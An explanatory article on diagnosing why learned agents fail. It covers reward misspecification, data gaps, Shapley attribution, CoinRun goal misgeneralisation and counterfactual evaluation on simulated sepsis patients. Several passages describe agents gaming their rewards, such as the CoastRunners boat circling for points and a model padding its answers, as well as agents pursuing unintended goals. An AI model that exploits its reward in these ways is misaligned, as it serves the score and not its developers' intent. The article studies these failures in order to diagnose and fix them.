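# Attributing an agent failure to its policy, environment, reward or training data

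## The parts of a learned agent and how each can cause a failure

A learned agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over many steps towards a goal, following a rule it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Examples include game-playing programs, driverless cars, warehouse robots and the language-model agents that write software or operate websites. When an agent fails, the log usually shows what it did. Finding out why is harder, because the same bad outcome can start in what the agent learned, the world it acted in, the score its developers trained it on, or situations that its training left out. These causes need different repairs, so improving the score won't help if a robot failed because it slipped on ice.

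### The agent loop

An agent and its environment take turns. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including tools, test software, other people and chance events. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of part of it. The agent's *policy*, a learned rule that usually takes the form of a neural network, turns what the agent has observed so far into an action. The action alters the environment, and the next step begins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the change as a random draw:

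$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. If more than one next state is possible, the same action can end well or badly. Researchers call this *environment stochasticity*. A *trajectory* is the full, ordered record of one run's observations, actions and outcome.

Language-model agents have one more part, the *scaffold*, which is the instructions, tools and software around the model. Many engineers call it a harness. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to turn that text into actions such as opening a file or pressing a button. Zhang and colleagues list six jobs for the scaffold. It converts raw feedback into something the model can read, selects what goes into the model's context, controls retries and stopping, translates the model's proposals into operations,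 stores memory between steps, and enforces permissions and budgets. A single call to the model can therefore lead to several actions, or to none.

Physical agents often have a similar layer. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook for engineers, describes safety filters that replace a dangerous action with a nearby safe one before the machine moves. Bista advises developers to log both the proposed and the executed action, because otherwise the agent will next be trained on actions that never happened.

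### The training chain

The policy results from several earlier choices. Developers first choose the situations in which the agent will practise, or the recorded examples it will learn from. They also choose a *reward*, the score used to rank behaviour. It may come from a formula, a model trained to predict human preferences, or a program such as a software test. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights over thousands of rounds to make actions with higher rewards more probable. Finally, someone deploys the policy, perhaps inside a scaffold, in an environment that may differ from the one it practised in.

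*Reward misspecification* means the reward ranks unwanted behaviour above the behaviour its designers wanted. Bista's examples include a network controller that raises traffic volume by letting delays grow past their limit, and a language model that pads its answers because the scoring model rates longer answers as better. A *data gap* is a kind of situation that is missing from the training data, or too rare in it for the agent to learn the right behaviour.

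Training data can also cause a failure if its tasks are too hard or too easy for the model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a manual based on the author's own broken training runs, explains how this happens with a common training method that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

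Optimisation can fail even when the data and reward are sound. In one of Verma's runs, a 14-billion-parameter model was learning to repair software bugs. Within about 30 training steps, its outputs became identical and it stopped learning.

The environment can contribute to a failure both in training and in use. A bug in a training simulator can reward behaviour that is impossible in reality, and Bista warns that an agent may find such a bug before any human does. Bista's examples include a simulator that assigns one user to several drones at once and radio models that favour physically impossible positions.

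### Proximate causes and root causes

Accident investigators sort causes by how directly they led to the harm. NASA (2018) defines a *proximate cause* as the event that directly produced the outcome and that, "if eliminated or modified, would have prevented it". An *intermediate cause* directly produced the proximate cause and, if eliminated or modified, would have prevented the proximate cause. A *root cause* is an earlier condition whose removal would prevent the failure from happening again.

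The policy is always the proximate cause of what an agent does, apart from any change that a scaffold or safety filter makes to its output. Given the same observations, only a different policy would have acted differently. "The policy chose badly" is therefore true of every bad action, so it hardly helps an investigator explain a particular failure. The optimiser sets the network's weights using the data and reward it is given, so the policy's faults originate in training. A developer who only blocks the bad action leaves the source of those faults in place for the next training run.

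A robot may drive exactly as it should and still slip on ice and slide into a wall, so the last event before the damage is not always something the agent did. The search for earlier causes also has no natural end. A person wrote the wrong reward, for example, and perhaps did so because of a deadline or a missing review. Engineers usually stop at the earliest condition they can change. Legal responsibility for the failure is a separate matter.

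### Defining a cause by intervention

NASA's wording describes a single past event, so applying it literally requires a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened in that run if one thing had been different. Nobody can repeat the run with the same chance events, so failure rates are easier to work with. An *intervention* changes one component while holding the others fixed, and the component is a cause of failure to the extent that the change alters how often the agent fails. Machine-learning researchers have long done this under the name of ablation, which Bista says lets them attribute a component's effect "rather than guess" at it.

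To test whether the reward caused a learned agent's failure, developers can correct the reward and retrain the agent. They must hold the other inputs fixed: the training situations, the optimiser, the amount of training and the test environment. Every weight in the network may change, but the comparison is still valid because the reward affects the agent's behaviour through the weights.

The answer also depends on which replacement is used. *Agents that Matter* (2026) replaced members of language-model agent teams with each of five substitute models. The ranking of members by importance changed with the substitute, mostly among the less important members. One small model produced almost no useful actions, so substituting it was much like removing the team member. Likewise, a measured effect of "the reward" is the effect of replacing one particular reward with another.

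The scaffold is the easiest component to change, because changing it requires no retraining. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, which raised the score by 11.0 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Some of the gain came from runs that no longer hit the time limit, but 8.6 points remained after all timed-out runs were excluded. Changing the model inside a fixed scaffold made a difference of only 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another. A developer who blamed the model for the points lost to the original scaffold would have replaced the wrong component.

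The effect of changing one component can depend on the others, and this causes most of the difficulty in assigning blame. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which the ranking of two models reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons when the scaffold changed. Zhang and colleagues crossed four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks, collecting 52,168 trajectories, and found that the best scaffold varied with the model and the benchmark. Some pairs finished their runs more reliably than the averages for the scaffold and the model would predict, and others finished less reliably.

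### A delivery robot with two faults

In a hypothetical example, a robot carries crates across a cold store, and a run fails if the crate arrives broken or does not arrive. The robot succeeds in 70% of runs. Even the best possible policy would succeed in only 90%, because the floor is sometimes icy and the robot's sensors cannot detect the ice.

The robot's training had two faults. The reward increased with speed but did not decrease when a crate broke. The training data contained almost no ramps, though the cold store has several. The developers retrain the robot with each fault corrected separately, and then with both corrected.

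| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original reward, original data | 70% |
| Corrected reward, original data | 74% |
| Original reward, fuller data | 72% |
| Corrected reward, fuller data | 88% |

The robot learns to slow down on the ramps only when it has both the corrected reward and the fuller data. With the corrected reward alone, it learns that breaking crates is penalised but rarely encounters the ramps, where most of them break. With the fuller data alone, it practises on the ramps at length but learns to take them at full speed, because the uncorrected reward favours speed.

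The original robot fails in 30% of runs. Ten of those 30 percentage points are due to chance, because no policy could succeed in more than 90% of runs. Another 2 are due to imperfect learning, because the repaired training achieves only 88% success. The remaining 18 are due to the reward and the data together.

The 10 points of chance depend on this floor and these sensors, and grit on the ice or a better camera would change the figure. In practice, the ceiling of 90% is rarely known. A hand-written controller that succeeds in 85% of runs proves that the best policy does at least as well, but does not show how much better it could do. Without a known ceiling, the developers could say only that 12 points remained unexplained.

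The smaller differences would also be hard to measure. With independent test runs, it takes about 970 runs of each robot for a gap between 70% and 74% to just exceed the usual 95% margin of error, and about 4,000 for a gap between 70% and 72%. Bista recommends testing both versions on the same starting conditions and comparing the results pair by pair, which removes some of the noise. Training also adds noise, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers produce different policies. Verma treats a 2-point gain from a single training run as indistinguishable from luck and asks for at least three runs.

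Even if the four rates are exact, they don't settle how many of the 18 points are due to the reward. If the developers correct the reward first, that gains 4 points, and correcting the data then gains 14. If they correct the data first, that gains 2 points, and correcting the reward then gains 16. The reward's share is therefore 4 or 16 points depending on the order, and nothing about the robot favours either order.

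Testing one component at a time does not settle the matter either. In the original robot, repairing only the reward gains 4 points and repairing only the data gains 2, which accounts for 6 of the 18 points. In the repaired robot, restoring only the reward fault loses 16 points and restoring only the data fault loses 14, a total of 30 rather than 18. The totals differ because of an interaction between the repairs, which together gain 12 points more than the sum of their separate gains. If neither repair ever spoils a run that would have gone well without it, at least 12 runs in every 100 need both.

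Accountants face the same problem when they explain why one financial forecast differs from the last. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), written for banks, points out that when inputs are replaced one at a time, their contributions always add up to the full difference, but the size of each contribution depends on the order of replacement.

### The Shapley value and what it hides

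A standard remedy is to average over all the orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the gain in success rate when the developers correct the set of components $S$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. For $n$ components in all, forming the set $N$, the share of component $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

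The bracket is what component $i$ adds when the components in $S$ already work correctly. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those components come before $i$. For the robot there are two orders, each with weight one half. The reward's share is (4 + 16)/2 = 10 points and the data's share is (2 + 14)/2 = 8. The shares always add up to the total gain, which is 18 points here. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) sets out this property.

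The method needs a result for every combination of components. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied it to language-model agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module used either a weak default model or a stronger one, and they tested all 16 combinations, using the task success rate as $v$. Testing 16 combinations is practical when a swap means calling a different model, but it may not be when each combination requires a new training run.

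*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares this method with one that changes the components in their causal order, upstream ones first, and so needs far fewer combinations. However, the alternative ignores how a component's effect depends on what has already changed. It also would not help with the robot, because reward and data both feed into the optimiser and neither is upstream of the other.

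Averaging over orders also discards information that a developer needs. The table shows the robot next to two imaginary robots with identical Shapley values.

| Robot | Neither fixed | Reward only | Data only | Both | Shapley value, reward | Shapley value, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that need joint repair | 70% | 74% | 72% | 88% | 10 | 8 |
| Independent faults | 70% | 80% | 78% | 88% | 10 | 8 |
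| Overlapping faults | 70% | 86% | 84% | 88% | 10 | 8 |

Correcting the reward adds 4 points in the first case, 10 in the second and 16 in the third, so a company with money for only one repair would want to know which case applies to its robot. The figure of 10 matches the actual gain only when the faults are independent.

Overlap between parts skews one-at-a-time tests in the opposite direction from joint faults. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three agents all supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so each gets zero credit in a removal test. The Shapley value divides the 14 points equally among them.

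The shares also depend on how the analyst divides up the components. Suppose the fuller data came in two batches, ramps without loads and ramps with loads, and each batch is useless without the other. If the analyst counts them as two components, each batch receives 5 points and the reward's share drops from 10 to 8, although the robot and its faults have not changed.

Reporting the interaction separately avoids some of this. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of language models on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into the effects of the model and the scaffold, their interaction, and the variation between repeated runs. Yet its headline "harness share" adds the whole interaction to the scaffold's own effect. By the same formula, the reward would account for 68% of the variation among the four versions of the delivery robot and the data for 50%, a total of 118% because both shares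 include the interaction. The four success rates are more informative than any division of the variation into shares, and with two components they take no more space to report.

### First checks in practice

Few teams have the resources to retrain an agent in every combination, so practitioners begin with quick checks that suggest where to look. Bista and Verma both recommend running these before changing the learning algorithm, and Verma says that almost none of the failures people blame on the algorithm are caused by it. That claim reflects one engineer's experience, mostly with language models on one or a few processors, but the checks are quick enough to run anyway.

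Bista's first test of the environment is to run simple scripted policies, with no learning involved: one that acts at random, one that does nothing, a greedy one, a cautious one and one known to be bad. If any of them produces an impossible result, such as a negative delay or more customers served than exist, the simulator is wrong. If a scripted expert completes the task, the task is at least possible, and the developer can look for the cause of the failure elsewhere.

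To check the reward, the developer compares it with a measure of real success that was not used in training. Verma's sign of a bad reward is that training reward rises while the real measure falls. Bista illustrates the comparison with invented figures for a network controller. The learned policy scores 18.7 on reward, against 14.2 for the existing hand-written controller, but it raises the 95th-percentile delay from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds. Retraining under a stricter limit on delay lowers the reward to 16.4 and the delay to 18.7 milliseconds. Bista adds that reward and real success may agree in normal conditions and diverge under stress, so a good correlation in normal conditions is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

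A related check catches some bad rewards before training starts. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, describes running the untrained or partly trained policy once, sorting its attempts into successes, attempts on the wrong object and other failures, and then scoring them all with the proposed reward. If wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably produce more of them. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In every study that the check flagged, the learned reward produced more wrong-object attempts than a correct reward did. In the other studies, the learned reward produced no more of them than the correct one.

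Verma assesses the training data by checking how often the model solves the tasks before training. A rate near 0% or near 100% means that the agent can learn little from them. When an agent learns only from recorded behaviour, Bista measures how far its chosen actions lie from the nearest recorded actions, since a large distance means that the agent is guessing. Comparing observations from training and use in a similar way shows whether the environment now differs from the one in the training data.

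How a run ends can help show whether the scaffold or surrounding software is at fault. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether a run finished normally and whether it solved the task, because a run can end cleanly with the wrong answer or crash after doing the work. In training, Verma treats a reward that stays flat with no error message as a warning sign. One known fault of this kind keeps the updated weights from reaching the program that generates the model's attempts. The test's scoring can also be wrong. For example, a math grader may reject a correct answer because the model wrote 1/2 and the answer key has 0.5.

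Bista's manual begins with the environment and Verma's with the data, probably because Bista's examples are drones and networks in purpose-built simulators, while Verma trains language models largely on existing sets of tasks. For the robot in the cold store, either order would reveal both faults. Its training reward would rise along with the number of broken crates, and a comparison of observations would show that ramps were missing from its training.

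Verma's rule for repairs is to change one variable per run, which helps show what each change did, but the rule is hard to keep, as Verma's own runs illustrate. After the bug-repairing model collapsed, the next run added two stabilisers together, which Verma describes as a bundle of fixes rather than a controlled experiment. The collapse stopped, but a steady learning signal did not appear until two runs later, after changes to the reward and to the way the training averaged over long and short answers. No run tested those later changes without the stabilisers, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the success.

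Following the rule strictly could have misled a team working on the cold store. If the team had corrected the reward and gained 4 points, then restored the old reward, tried the fuller data and gained 2 points, it might reasonably have concluded that neither fault mattered much. It would have missed the 18-point gain from making both changes together, which needed only one more training run.

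## A game agent that ran past its coin

The cold-store robot's faults were known from the start. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers had a real failure whose cause they could test by retraining the agent.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, which also ends the level. A program generates each level from a seed number, so new levels are always available.

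In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 game levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

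This is the standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, wherever it lay. But in the training levels the agent could always get the coin by going right, so training did not distinguish between the two goals.

### How often it missed, and what fixed it

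An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the same scale and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script with no learning, which only moved or jumped to the right, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 percentage points plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one recorded level, the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

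Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a policy would pick up a coin it could not see. Their agent picked up the coin more often than that, so the coin may have influenced its path.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it more. The experiment changed the training data but not the reward or the learning algorithm, and it is the best evidence that a data gap caused the failure.

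But the variation has to be of the right kind. In a maze game from the same study, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Its performance improved as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

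### What the value estimates showed

The CoinRun agent's network had an *actor* output that chose the next move and a *critic* output that estimated the agent's future reward. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's moves. Those estimates are therefore a second source of evidence about what the agent learned to seek.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the critic had learned to value the end wall.

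The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the actor was also heading for it. An agent seeking the wall would stop there, or turn back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. An investigator who relied only on the value estimates would have correctly concluded that the coin hardly mattered, but would have misjudged where the agent was going.

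### A boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar-looking failure in an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

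DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping reward*, which developers give along the way to make a distant objective easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best. A safe form rewards progress and deducts the same amount when the agent loses it, so going in a circle gains nothing. The targets in CoastRunners reappeared, so every circle earned more points.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) asks whether the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the track had lacked a lagoon. It probably would not have learned this trick. On a track where circling didn't pay off, finishing the race might even have earned the most under the same reward, and OpenAI would have had no sign of a problem. Removing the lagoon would have stopped the circling but left a reward that could fail again on the next track.

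### Scoring the failed run with the training reward

Both agents were skilful, but neither did what its developers wanted. Langosco and colleagues point out that unintended behaviour scores well on the training reward when that reward is misspecified, but poorly when the agent's goal has misgeneralised.

An investigator can turn this into a test by using the training reward to score both the failed run and the intended behaviour in the same situation. If the failed run scores higher, the reward is the first thing to suspect. If it scores lower and training included few or no situations of that kind, the first thing to suspect is the training data. If it scores lower in a situation that was common in training, that suggests another cause, perhaps the optimiser, a network that is too small, or bad luck.

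| Failed run | Its training reward | Reward for intended behaviour | Situation common in training? | First suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent misses a moved coin | 0 | 10 | No | Data |
| Boat circles the lagoon | About 120 | 100 (average human score, rescaled) | Yes | Reward |

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose scores leave little doubt that it failed. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training an expert bot accompanied it and visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own reward. It would usually have scored about zero by doing nothing.

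A low score does not by itself show that the agent was pursuing a wrong goal. A CoinRun agent that falls into lava also scores 0. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability. Their definition therefore requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little extra tuning.

Langosco and colleagues approach competence through probability. For a trajectory $\tau$, they compare

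$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability of the trajectory given an agent pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights $\eta(R)$. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, is its probability given a *device*, a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low test reward and $p_{\text{agt}}>p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. On artificial paths in a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that Langosco and colleagues never define "low" reward. This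 omission hardly matters when the scores are 0 and 10, but someone has to choose a cut-off to classify an agent that earns 80% of the possible reward.

Checking whether a situation was "common in training" also takes care. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and shields protected it from the monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had earned reward for apples in training and never for shields, but too little of that training took place without monsters. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

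Language models can have either fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites feedback that made models more convincing but no more correct. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions with the label used in training but fell to zero on the same questions with a different label.

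### Why training behaviour cannot reveal the goal

"Move right" is an inference from what the agent did, and its behaviour in training could never have supported it over "get the coin". Let $R$ be a reward of 10 for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels the two come at the same moment, so $R(\tau)=R'(\tau)$ for every successful or failed run. The learning algorithm receives only these numbers. Given the same random starting numbers, it would produce exactly the same network from either reward, however long the training lasted. Armstrong and colleagues express the resulting failure as

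$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}},\qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^{R}$ and $\pi^{R'}$ are the best policies for the rewards $R$ and $R'$, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ is the set of test levels. Which goal the agent appears to pursue in $\mathcal{E}'$ depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning what its network and algorithm learn most easily.

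Ng and Russell described this problem before CoinRun existed, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out a reward from observed behaviour, and they showed that many different rewards make the same observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is an extreme example, because it makes every policy equally good.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that behaviour is optimal, which makes the reward even harder to infer. It describes a policy $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$ applied to a reward $R$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output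 the same policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't separate its planner from its reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both. A planner that maximises $R$ behaves exactly like one that minimises $-R$, and the second description is barely longer than the first. Some of the simplest descriptions are also useless, such as a zero reward with a planner that has the whole policy built in. The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined that term precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their construction works for any policy.

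This leaves at least two accounts of the CoinRun failure. The agent may be competently seeking the right-hand end of the level, or it may be seeking the coin but able to recognise it only beside the wall, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues mention. Testing on new levels can rule out some accounts, as the permeable wall did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for one class of problems, but their result assumes a particular relation between reward and behaviour. Without such an assumption, observing more behaviour does not remove the ambiguity about the planner.

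Both accounts of CoinRun call for the same repair: adding training levels with the coin in other places. Retraining on those levels worked. That result is the basis for the claim that missing data caused the failure, so the claim doesn't depend on knowing which goal the agent was actually pursuing.

A developer who cannot create such levels is in a harder position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system trained to answer questions about things its developers can't observe directly. The system might learn to report its own best estimate, or to give whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that the system learns to answer honestly, even if all the feedback is correct.

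### Detecting and reducing the failure

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some of them on two goals in succession, then tested them in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to some of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. A separate model predicted the choices from the training history alone, and did better than versions that, for example, used only the last training stage. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second.

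Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The inductive bias evidently varies with the set-up, and Brown and Young tested only one network design and one learning algorithm.

Another approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Reading the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and not to step into lava, but had no rule for getting around it. After retraining, the policy solved randomised versions of the task. Few agents have a policy small enough to read this way.

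Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to compare the training images with images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information for the new levels. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person selected the coin reward by choosing between two pictures. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

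Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an agent can still learn the wrong goal when developers include a small share of training levels where it conflicts with the intended one. Suppose that total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that the goals conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 unit of reward on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore settle on the wrong goal whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$.

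In their experiments, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in a third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible result and its own:

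$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

$V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. An agent that runs to the wrong place has high regret in levels where the goals conflict, so the method selects those levels more often. In a maze where cheese usually lay in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when such levels made up 1% of the training levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a solver that computed the best possible result for each level. When an estimate replaced the solver, it did worse than ordinary training in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. If no training level separates the goals, the method has no such levels to select unless it can create them by editing others.

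### A reward nobody has checked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels where the goals conflict, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there. This raises an objection to the distinction between reward faults and data gaps, because a reward nobody has checked outside the usual levels may not match what its designers intended.

Suppose the CoinRun programmers had written the reward as 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. The table gives the expected behaviour for each reward on each set of levels. The top row matches the experiments, and the bottom row is inferred.

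| Training reward | Coin always at the end | Coin moved in enough levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for touching the coin | Runs past a moved coin | Usually collects a moved coin |
| 10 for reaching the right-hand end | Runs past a moved coin | Runs past a moved coin |

The two agents in the middle column could have identical weights, since their rewards never differed in training. The scoring test still attributes their failures to different causes, because it depends on a line of reward code that had no effect on the agent. Running past the coin earns 0 under the coin reward, so the test points to the training data. Under the other reward it earns 10, more than stopping at the coin, so the test points to the reward.

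Developers can still use the verdict to predict which repair will work. If the reward is for reaching the coin, adding levels is enough. If it is for reaching the right-hand end, they must correct both the reward and the data, as in the cold store. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also notes that a wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur together.

It is harder to tell a data gap from a reward fault when people or a learned model give the scores. A program scores every situation, including those its programmers never considered, but human raters may have no view on a moved coin until they see one. If they then say that they always meant the coin, they are deciding it then. When the reward didn't cover the situation, calling the failure a data gap or a reward fault is partly a choice. Developers can make that choice earlier by scoring a few staged runs in unusual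 levels before training, though they have to guess which levels will matter.

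## Separating bad decisions from bad luck in simulated sepsis patients

In CoinRun, researchers could generate as many new levels as they liked and count how often the agent missed the coin. A particular patient's death is a single event, and a failure rate doesn't directly show whether it was due to a bad decision or bad luck. To find out, an investigator has to work out what would have happened to that patient under a different treatment.

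Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to study the problem. They imagined a hospital considering a treatment policy learned from its records. Trying the policy on real patients would be risky, so the hospital might first ask whether patients who died under its doctors would have lived under the new policy. A malpractice claimant likewise has to show that the injury would not have happened without the substandard care.

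*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) divides causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" is a question about doing, and an experiment can answer it. "Did braking hard prevent an accident yesterday?" is a question about imagining, because nobody can repeat yesterday's drive without the braking. The question about the dead patient is also about imagining.

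### The patients and the learned policy

Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), recorded in levels such as low, normal and high. At every step the policy chooses any combination of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The reward is 1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

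Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 patient records using a strong policy in place of doctors. They computed this policy from the simulator's true probabilities and had it take a random alternative action 5% of the time to vary the records. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, counted how often each remaining state followed each treatment, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. In that model, any untried combination of state and treatment led to death, so the learned policy never chose one.

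The learned policy did worse than the doctors' policy, although the model predicted it would do much better. Over 100 repeats of the whole procedure, the doctors' policy earned an average reward of 0.31, and the model predicted 0.81 for the learned policy. When Oberst and Sontag ran the learned policy in the simulator, it earned −0.27.

*Weighted importance sampling*, a standard check that did not use the model, was also misleading. It gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled what the learned policy would have chosen. On the training records, it estimated a reward of 0.61 for the learned policy, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.99. On fresh records, it estimated 0.32, which would have made the learned policy about as good as the doctors'.

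The missing glucose readings may explain less of this failure than one would expect. When Oberst and Sontag left glucose and diabetes in the records, the learned policy still earned only −0.19. But this also raised the number of states from 144 to 1,440 without adding any patients to learn from, and they say they cannot tell how much the added information and the larger number of states each contributed.

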